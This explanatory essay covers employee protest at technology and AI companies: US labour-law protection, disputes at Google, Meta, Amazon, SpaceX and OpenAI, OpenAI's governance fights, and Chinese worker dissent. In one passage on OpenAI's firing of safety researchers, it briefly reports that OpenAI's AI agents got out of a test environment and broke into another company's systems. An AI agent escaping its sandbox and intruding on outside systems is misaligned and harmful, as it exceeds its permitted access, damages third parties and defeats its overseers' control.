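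Even a protest with a clear link to working conditions can fail on the third question. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets did not mention it, and the Court considered the attack disloyal. Staff who publicly condemn their company's AI without mentioning their own working conditions run a similar risk.

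Some lawyers want broader protection. Crain argues that when a company uses its ethical commitments to recruit staff, those commitments become part of what it offers them, like a fringe benefit. Employees who protest when the company breaks its word would then be defending a working condition. No court has adopted this theory, but it would fit DeepMind researchers who joined because of Google's pledge on weapons. Gaskins (2026), in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, similarly argues that the Act can protect climate advocacy if employees present climate change as a workplace issue. In 2021 the NLRB's acting general counsel also took a broad view of the clause, and Foley & Lardner's *Labor Board General Counsel Takes Broad View of Concerted Activity Protection* warned employers that protection could extend to social justice movements.

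### The Meta and Google petitions

Meta staff who petitioned in 2026 against the company's recording of their computer use had a much stronger legal position than Google staff who petition against a weapons contract. On 12 May, employees in at least five American offices put up flyers for the petition, Bansal reports. On the flyers, they asked colleagues whether they wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and they cited the National Labor Relations Act in both the flyers and the petition, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta replied that it was building agents to do everyday computer tasks, and that its models needed real examples of how people do them.

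The petition was concerted activity, and monitoring at work is a working condition. The NLRB held in 1997 that employers must bargain with a union over hidden surveillance cameras. Many Meta employees thought they were helping to build their own replacements, and the company was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, so their jobs were at stake too. Flyers that employees left on vending machines had good protection, because *Eastex* covers leaflets in non-working areas. Protection for those left in meeting rooms was more doubtful.

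In early June, besides the half-hour pauses, Meta let employees request a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme over security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). By September it had suspended the programme, after staff protests and an internal leak of data the programme had collected (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The petition had won only small concessions before the security problem emerged, so the leak was probably the more immediate cause. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta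 employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). They have not proved this, but the allegation shows how monitoring could affect someone's job.

A petition against a weapons contract, such as the 2018 letter about Project Maven, is just as concerted, but its purpose poses a difficulty. The Maven signers argued that the contract was wrong and would hurt Google's brand and recruitment. The moral argument concerns other people, and the business argument concerns the company's interests more than its employees'. The signers' demand also concerned the choice of products and customers, which courts generally leave to management.

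The NLRB would be more likely to protect a petition that asked Google not to assign anyone to weapons work without consent, or not to punish those who refused, because these demands concern employees' own duties and job security. This would be true even if the staff who signed it also disliked the contract. But they would have to give up, or at least play down, the demand that most of them cared about.

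### Google's dismissals in November 2019

A dispute at Google nearly led to a court test of whether the law protects a protest about a customer. In 2019 employees petitioned the company not to supply cloud technology to US Customs and Border Protection. In late November Google fired Laurence Berland, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke. It also put Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer, on leave and fired her two weeks later.

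Google said it had fired the petitioners for looking at highly confidential information they had no right to see, not for their petition. Berland, who had signed up for updates to some colleagues' calendars, testified that he wanted to find out what part an anti-union consultancy was playing in Google's censorship of internal criticism. The NLRB's prosecutors replied that Google had given staff access to the documents and calendars he used. Spiers had created a pop-up about the right to organise that appeared when colleagues visited Google's community guidelines or the consultancy's website.

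The prosecutors' view of the petition depended on who was president. Under Donald Trump, they dismissed three of the workers' claims because they thought the law did not protect opposition to work for immigration agencies. They revived the claims under Joe Biden, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Says Staff Have No Right to Protest Its Choice of Clients*. When the trial opened in August 2021, Google's lawyer argued that firing employees for protesting against a choice of customers "would not violate the Act", Bloomberg Law reported under the same title in 2021. Google made this argument in the alternative, since it still denied firing the workers for the protest.

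No judge ruled on the complaint. Berland settled privately in July 2021, and the trial then stopped while the two sides disputed whether Google's chief legal officer had to testify. According to Vice's *Google settles with four engineers over complaint it fired them for organizing*, the judge also ordered Google to hand over 1,507 internal documents about its work with the consultancy. Many of the documents concerned Project Vivian, a plan to discourage unionisation. Google said it had decided not to use the consultancy's materials or ideas.

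In March 2022 the remaining workers settled on undisclosed terms. Their lawyer said the workers were emotionally exhausted, Dave and Love reported. None of the four fired workers in the settlement returned to Google, and the documents stayed secret. "There is no real recourse," Spiers said (Masmoudi, 2022, *Today's News & Commentary*).

Crain thinks Google would "undoubtedly" have won if the workers had not also been organising a union. Under existing precedents, Google probably would have won on the petition, but "undoubtedly" is too strong, since the prosecutors had changed their minds. Section 7 directly protects organising, so the workers' best argument was that Google had punished them for investigating its anti-union campaign and telling colleagues about their rights.

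### Amazon and SpaceX

In April 2020, Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers in Seattle. They had led a group of employees who wanted Amazon to cut its carbon emissions and stop helping oil companies. As Covid-19 spread, they also criticised conditions in Amazon's warehouses and invited colleagues to an online discussion with warehouse workers. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies and that the right to criticise working conditions did not come with "blanket immunity" from its rules.

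The NLRB's investigators found merit in the two women's charge that Amazon had retaliated against them. In September 2021, shortly before the hearing, Amazon agreed to pay their lost wages and to notify staff of their right to organise. Neither woman returned to the company. Their earlier climate campaign would have raised the same difficulty as the petitions at Google, but warehouse safety is a working condition. Under *Eastex*, office staff can campaign for better conditions for other workers, so the law protected the two women much more clearly on this issue.

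In June 2022 SpaceX employees wrote a letter calling the public behaviour of the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". They asked the company to distance itself from his behaviour and to enforce its harassment rules consistently. SpaceX soon fired several of the letter's organisers. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the letter had made other employees feel bullied into signing and that SpaceX had no need for "overreaching activism".

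In January 2024 the NLRB's prosecutors accused SpaceX of illegally firing eight employees. The letter's harassment demand gave the prosecutors a good argument that it concerned working conditions, but its criticism of Musk's posts was harder to connect to the job. SpaceX sued the agency the next day, claiming its structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the NLRB from pursuing the case during the lawsuit.

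The case ended over a second dispute, about whether SpaceX came under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines. SpaceX argued that it did because it carries people and cargo. The agency that administers the law agreed in January 2026, and the NLRB dropped the charges the following month for lack of jurisdiction. More than three and a half years after the dismissals, nobody had ruled on whether they were lawful. The Railway Labor Act protects union organising but gives much less protection to non-union employees who write a letter.

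### The Nimbus campaign

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. That October more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees backed an anonymous letter in the *Guardian* asking their companies to withdraw. They feared the technology would help Israel watch Palestinians and expand its settlements. The campaign No Tech for Apartheid, which includes staff and outside activists, organised petitions and protests over the next few years.

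Google said the contract was for government ministries using its ordinary commercial cloud and was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. In April 2024 *Time* reported on a document showing that Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. This made Google's assurance less convincing, although it did not show what the ministry used the cloud for.

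The campaign became more disruptive after the war in Gaza began. In March 2024 Google fired an engineer who had interrupted the head of its Israeli business at a conference in New York. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people that evening. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

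Google said the protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and physically stopped colleagues from working. It said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was personally involved. The organisers said some of those fired had only watched or talked to the protesters. They also said the sit-ins were about working conditions, because the protesters had demanded an end to the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. Some of the fired workers filed a charge with the NLRB, but there is no known ruling in their favour.

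The sit-in was a weak test of whether the law protects workers who pursue the campaign's aims. The Supreme Court decided in 1939 that the Act does not protect workers who seize their employer's property, although the NLRB has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on the premises. A judge could therefore rule against the people who refused to leave an executive's office and never consider whether they had a right to protest against Nimbus. Those whom the organisers describe as bystanders have a better case if that description is accurate. Microsoft's dismissals over protests against its work for Israel raise a similar difficulty, since the company could cite disruption as well as the protesters' cause.

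### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was its technical contact.

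OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

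The researchers gave their side in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They explained each case separately:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The letter argues that close contact with METR was his job, and that he tried to follow policies the company was still developing.
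- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still check how they reason. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

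They also denied leaking information to a news site about a model design that was supposedly harder to monitor. A rumour linked them to a shared board-level memo, but they said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

Both sides agree that at least some of the three handled sensitive information, but they disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether OpenAI's stated reason for the firings was the real one. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect confidential material, particularly during a security investigation. But its claim that the policies were "clear" is hard to accept without details, since the letter says they were changing during the investigation. The researchers' account has a weakness too, because if the policies were unsettled, an employee could have acted in good faith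 and still gone further than managers had approved. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without the investigation's findings.

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and set out how staff may work with outside groups. The researchers feared that colleagues would otherwise stop raising concerns because they could not tell what might get them fired. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because it did not publicly tell staff what the three had done wrong.

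Section 7 would probably not help the three much. They were mainly trying to protect the public, much as nurses speak up for patients, and their contacts with METR and other companies were part of their assigned work. Their former colleagues would have better protection if they jointly asked for clearer disciplinary rules, because those rules directly affect their job security.

### How companies restrict discussion

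Companies can also make protest harder by limiting what staff discuss at work. In August 2019 Google issued community guidelines in which it told employees to do their jobs and not spend working time debating other subjects. Managers and forum moderators were to step in when discussions became disruptive. In November Google replaced its weekly company-wide meetings with monthly ones about products and business. Pichai blamed low attendance and a coordinated effort to leak what executives said there. The company later required moderators for large internal discussion groups and shut many mailing lists.

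Two smaller technology companies went further by restricting political discussion and offering employees money to leave, which in Hirschman's terms encouraged exit over voice. In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told staff not to debate political causes unrelated to the company's mission. He offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed, and about 60 people, or 5% of the workforce, accepted. In April 2021 the software company Basecamp banned political and social discussion on its internal systems after an argument about a list of customers' names that some employees had found funny. About a third of its roughly 60 employees accepted a similar severance offer.

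In late 2022 Meta issued rules telling staff not to discuss subjects such as abortion, gun rights, vaccines and political movements on its internal forum, in order to keep divisive politics out of the office. In January 2025 it also used its rules on internal speech against criticism of company governance, deleting posts that objected to its choice of Dana White, a mixed martial arts executive and friend of Trump, for its board.

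In May 2025, during protests over its contracts with Israel, Microsoft filtered email, and employees found that messages containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" and "genocide" did not reach their recipients. Microsoft said that people had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues and that it was trying to reduce these unsolicited messages. It pointed out that staff could discuss politics in a separate forum. The organisers of No Azure for Apartheid called the filtering censorship and said that messages containing "Israel" still got through. Limiting mass emails was reasonable, but a filter based on words could also block private messages between colleagues who wanted to talk.

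American law allows most of these rules. In 2014 the NLRB decided that staff could generally use company email for protected activity outside working time. OnLabor's *§7 Rights and Social Media* welcomed the decision. The board reversed it in 2019, and employees now have this right only if they have no other reasonable way to communicate. Axelrad argues that this hinders remote and hybrid workers, who rely on the employer's systems to reach each other.

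A company can lawfully ban talk of elections at work, but managers cannot use a ban on "politics" to silence complaints about wages or harassment. In 2021 staff at a Google data centre in South Carolina complained that they were not allowed to discuss their pay and that a technician, Shannon Wait, had been suspended over a pro-union Facebook post. Wait got her job back a week after her union filed the complaint. Google and its contractors admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to stop workers from discussing pay, according to CWA District 1's *CWA Local 1400/Alphabet Workers Union Wins Settlement with Google*.

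### Why employers want limits, and what limits do to organising

Employers have three main reasons for these rules, and the first is to keep people focused on their work. After the 2024 sit-ins, Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Many employees who never sign petitions probably agree, and some may support the cause but dislike arguing about it at work.

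Employers must also protect staff from harassment. In 2017 Google fired James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo claiming that biological differences partly explained why few women worked in technology. An NLRB lawyer concluded that the law protected some of his criticisms of Google, but not his statements about women, because they were discriminatory and disruptive. Strict moderation can help the targets of such remarks and protect activists, some of whom had received threats at Google.

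The third reason is leaks. Executives cannot speak frankly about an unfinished product if their remarks may appear online before the meeting ends. But a rule that stopped every leak would probably also have stopped the protest against Dragonfly.

The rules make organising slower and riskier. The Maven letter spread quickly because its organisers could reach colleagues across Google on shared systems. Without such systems, organisers have to contact people individually or use outside messaging apps, where they mostly reach colleagues who already agree with them. They may never hear from those who could have improved their argument or talked them out of it. Managers also lose early signs of discontent, such as the memes and questions Google once tracked.

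Protest is still possible under these restrictions, as the 2026 letter against Google's classified Pentagon agreement showed. But staff who cannot argue with management inside the company have more reason to go to the press, and management may then cite the leaks to justify closing more internal forums.

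## Staff influence over who controls OpenAI

Current or former OpenAI employees have twice tried to influence who controls the company. In November 2023 nearly all of its employees pressed the board to reinstate Sam Altman, and in 2025 a group of former employees tried to stop the company from ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Staff who protest against a contract or a customer, by contrast, usually accept that managers will make the next decision too. Control matters more than any single concession because whoever has it decides on every later contract, product and safety measure.

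OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors and employees could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors owed their duty to the mission, even if the business never made a profit. They did not answer to shareholders, and staff had no vote in choosing them.

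### The letter of November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who made the decision, had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In court in 2026, he confirmed writing the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). The board did not publish the memo, so most staff heard a serious accusation without seeing the evidence.

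On Monday employees circulated a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wanted the whole board to resign, new independent directors to replace it, and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to run (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

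Altman returned as CEO five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the signers had suggested as a director, became chair. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the dismissal. The staff got nearly everything they asked for, which makes this the most successful employee protest on record at an AI company.

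### Why it worked within days

OpenAI's board could not replace the 97% of employees who signed the staff letter, whereas Google could have replaced everyone who signed the Maven letter, fewer than 6% of its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the OpenAI letter, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

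Microsoft also made the signers' threat more credible by promising a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to believe because people would have to find new jobs one by one, and some would change their minds. Microsoft had its own reasons for making the offer. Nadella, its chief executive, later testified that investing in OpenAI had meant "taking a massive dependency" on the company, according to GeekWire. Few of the staff really wanted to work for Microsoft, Business Insider reported that December, but the board could not safely assume that they were bluffing.

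The crisis was financially urgent for staff because Altman's dismissal put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who had expected to sell some of their shares within weeks now faced the possibility that the shares would become worthless. The sale went ahead early in 2024.

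Employees had outside help in getting Altman reinstated. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were trying to bring him back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose his return. In the days after his dismissal, Altman and Microsoft executives also exchanged messages about candidates for the board. The revolt would have been a better test of what employees can do by themselves if investors had opposed it.

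### Loyalty, money, pressure or protest

In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations told California's attorney general that employees had supported Altman because of their financial stakes. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim" and no reason to doubt that the employees were sincere. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since the share sale gave the claim some support. But the financial motive better explains why staff wanted Altman back than why they threatened to leave, since those who left for Microsoft would have risked much of the value of their OpenAI shares.

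Some signers probably felt pressure from colleagues. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused had to consider how Altman and their teammates would treat them if he returned. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that staff had been afraid to oppose him and had been told that the company would be destroyed unless he returned immediately. Toner had reason to defend the dismissal, but Sutskever's conduct is consistent with the second part of her account. He signed the letter despite his own memo, and testified that he had been trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

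The signers were also protesting the board's conduct. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and they were angry that the board had reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This sounded reckless to people who had spent years building OpenAI, but it was defensible under the company's own rules, because the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the business. OpenAI's charter even commits the company to stop competing with another project and help it instead, if that project comes close to building AGI first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously.

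These motives are compatible, and a signature does not show which mattered most to the signer. Nearly all the signers evidently wanted OpenAI to survive. Few of them had seen the evidence about Altman's honesty, so it would be a mistake to read the letter as a verdict on it.

### What the letter did to the board

The nonprofit's board existed to restrain the company, and its strongest power was dismissing the chief executive. The staff showed that the board could not use this power without their consent. Any later board that wants to remove Altman has to expect the same response from the staff.

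OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever". In the following months it added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy. These changes are useful, but none would help a board whose staff threatened to leave. The old board was partly responsible for its own defeat. It dismissed a popular chief executive without preparing a case it could show employees, then replaced its first choice of interim successor within two days. Employees had good reason to distrust four people who would not say what Altman had done, and the board might have kept enough of the staff to survive if it had explained itself.

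### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 the new board proposed giving up much of the power its predecessor had tried to use. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

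OpenAI (2024) justified the plan mainly by its need for capital. It had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but its competitors were now investing hundreds of billions. Investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares. The company later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change. It also needed ordinary shares to compete for staff. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

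This is a serious argument for removing the profit caps and issuing ordinary shares, but a much weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, which investors had accepted since 2019. OpenAI later issued ordinary shares while keeping a form of that control, so the two changes did not have to go together.

### The former employees' campaign

Current staff had a financial reason to welcome the plan, and they organised no public protest comparable to the 2023 letter. The opposition came from former employees. OpenAI had once made departing staff sign strict agreements not to criticise it, but it released them from those agreements in 2024, which made a public campaign much less risky.

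On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission", Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). They also said it would breach the trust of employees and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, NBC San Diego reported. Former staff were well placed to make this second argument because they knew what the company had told them when it recruited them.

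Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief on 1 May, writing in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. She let several of Musk's claims continue, including one that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

The former employees also appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. In an open letter published on 23 April, Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign of lawyers, academics, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI staff, asked both to stop the restructuring. Ten of the listed signatories had worked at OpenAI, and seven of those had left in 2024, so the letter falls between employee activism and outside advocacy.

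Their argument had three main steps:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only a means to that end, so a competitive advantage does not by itself justify a change.
2. Nonprofit control lets the attorneys general enforce this purpose. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue, and most of them would want higher profits.
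3. No price could compensate the nonprofit, because money spent on other good causes would not give it the same influence over AGI.

For the third step, they imagined a nonprofit, founded to make nuclear technology safe, that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. The comparison works if OpenAI is likely to build AGI first. If several companies are about equally close, control of one of them is worth less, and a very rich foundation might do more good.

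### Why OpenAI changed its plan

On 5 May, less than two weeks after the letter was published, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general, but did not mention its former employees.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California probably had the most influence on OpenAI's reversal. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees went public, so the former employees cannot have prompted it. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. Her office had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI gave a similar account. OpenAI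 also had a practical reason to satisfy the attorneys general, who could go to court to block the deal.

Musk's lawsuit added to the pressure. Four days before the announcement, the judge confirmed that OpenAI would have to keep defending itself against the claim that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's silence about the case doesn't show that the lawsuit had no effect, since the company had good reason not to credit Musk, whom it accuses of harassing it to help his own AI company.

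The former employees had a smaller effect, which shows more clearly in the final terms than in the decision to change course. They had asked that OpenAI remain bound by its charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project. The attorneys general made the company adopt the charter as its guiding principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called this one of the "key concessions". The officials may have thought of it on their own, but the former employees had explained the reasons for it in detail in their letter.

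### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
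| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The most important condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission and give the Attorney General's office 21 days' notice before changing who controls the company.

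The campaigners called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They worried that the same people, with one exception, sat on both boards, and that shareholders could remove up to a third of the directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, another critic, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's most forceful attempt to assert itself was its dismissal of Altman, which OpenAI's staff helped to reverse.

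### The trial of 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). On 18 May a jury found, after about two hours, that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises, which was the former employees' main complaint.

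After the verdict, OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, remained on course to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). A listing would bring in more shareholders with a financial interest in how the directors use their powers. Staff concerned about safety can still appeal to the bodies that oversee it, as the three researchers OpenAI fired that autumn did in their open letter.

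## Dissent at Chinese technology and AI companies

OpenAI's staff were able to overturn their board's decision because they could organise openly, threaten to leave together and count on press coverage. Staff at Chinese companies have much less freedom to act this way. The government forbids independent unions and censors online speech. It also regulates AI companies and buys from them, so anyone who objects to a government contract is challenging the same authority that would hear the complaint. Chinese technology workers have still protested, mostly about working conditions, where the law often supports their claims.

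### The official union and the risks of organising

China has one legal union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. Employees can form a union at their company only if the federation approves it and admits it as a branch. A minority union like the one at Alphabet would therefore be unlawful. The federation helps workers with welfare and wage claims, but managers often hold office in its company branches. If employees stop work, the Trade Union Law requires the branch to speak for them and to help restore production.

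Chinese labour organisers risk their jobs, as American activists usually do, but they can also be detained. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Striking is not a crime, but prosecutors can charge organisers with "gathering a crowd to disrupt social order" or "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". In 2018 police in Shenzhen detained workers who had tried to form a union at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment, and later students who supported them. In 2021 Beijing police arrested Chen Guojiang, a courier who ran chat groups for thousands of delivery riders, and held him for almost a year.

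Employees risk much less if they bring an individual claim over wages, hours or dismissal, first to arbitration and then to court. But they cannot use such a claim to challenge what the company builds or whom it sells to.

### 996.ICU

Many Chinese technology companies expected staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, a schedule known as "996". That meant 72 hours a week at the workplace, or at least 60 hours of work after breaks, when the legal limit before overtime was 44. In March 2019 developers started a page called 996.ICU on Microsoft's code-hosting site, GitHub. The name came from a joke that people who work 996 end up in intensive care.

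GitHub suited the protest because its encrypted connections made it hard for censors to block a single page, and blocking the whole site would have hurt Chinese companies whose engineers needed it. Users, who could take part under pseudonyms, compiled a list of more than 100 companies that demanded 996 hours, including Huawei and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to Gizmodo. By May, more than 242,000 users had starred, or bookmarked, the page (Global Voices' *How Chinese tech workers are organizing the online #996 labor movement* (2019)). A star is a much weaker commitment than a signature, but few protests by technology workers anywhere have reached as many people.

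The organisers also wrote an "anti-996" licence for open-source software, which let others use the code only if they complied with labour law. This was a clever form of leverage, since technology companies depend heavily on free code and the developers who write it don't need a manager's permission to set its terms. But it could work only if developers of important software adopted the licence and someone was willing to enforce it.

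Several popular Chinese browsers, including some made by companies whose staff were complaining, soon restricted access to the 996.ICU page. In April, Microsoft and GitHub employees published a letter asking Microsoft to protect the page from censorship (Fox Business, *Microsoft workers join China's debate over grueling workweek*). They also argued from self-interest that multinational companies would otherwise "pit workers against each other in a race to the bottom" (Tech Monitor). The letter grew from about 30 signatures to 336, some of them from China (Globe Monitor, *US Microsoft and GitHub Workers Support Chinese IT Workers’ 996.ICU movement*). GitHub kept the page online, but there is no sign that Microsoft had intended to remove it.

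Some employers defended the schedule. Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma called 996 a blessing for people who wanted to succeed, though he later said companies should not force anyone to work it.

In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published edited summaries of ten overtime disputes, all of which the employees had won. One employee had lost his job at a parcel company after refusing to work 996 (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) explains that the authorities publish such summaries of earlier cases as models and that these were not a new judgment, although China Briefing's *"996" is Ruled Illegal* reported them as a ruling by the top court. The hours were already illegal, so the publication mainly told employers and lower courts to take the existing limits seriously.

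The campaign probably contributed to this. China Labour Bulletin's *White-collar workers aggregate data on their long working hours* attributes changes in the industry partly to the campaign and partly to bad publicity and deaths from overwork, but adds that overtime continued. The government was also reining in large internet companies that year for separate reasons.

### A spreadsheet and an intranet post

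In October 2021 four anonymous recent graduates published a spreadsheet called "Worker Lives Matter", where technology workers could enter their employer, position and hours. More than 4,000 people had done so within days, Horwitz (2021) reported. Most of them worked from about 10 a.m. to 9 p.m., five days a week. Pinduoduo, an online retailer, was the only major technology company whose staff still regularly reported 12-hour days, six days a week, according to The China Project's *A shared spreadsheet reveals working hours at China’s biggest internet companies*.

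Unverified volunteers supplied the figures, but these let applicants compare employers and helped workers decide whether to leave. The spreadsheet had no members and made no formal demands, so the authorities had less reason to treat it as an organisation. Its creators still changed its name to "Working Time" for "political sensitivity reasons", according to RADII's *‘Worker Lives Matter’ Spurs Discussion on Chinese Social Media*.

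Two months earlier, a woman at Alibaba had posted on the company's intranet that her manager had sexually assaulted her on a business trip and that the company had failed to act. More than 6,000 employees joined an online group calling for justice for her. That was over 2% of the workforce, a smaller share than signed Google's Maven letter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Alibaba fired the manager and that two senior employees resigned over how they had handled her complaint. Prosecutors later dropped the criminal case against him.

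The woman's colleagues won quick concessions, but only after her story spread across Chinese social media. Alibaba then dismissed ten employees for spreading her account outside the company (Liu and Huang, 2021, *Alibaba fires the staffers who leaked the sexual assault allegations*). In November it also fired the woman, accusing her of "spreading false information" (The China Project, *Did Alibaba retaliate by firing woman who spoke out*).

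### Disputes at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

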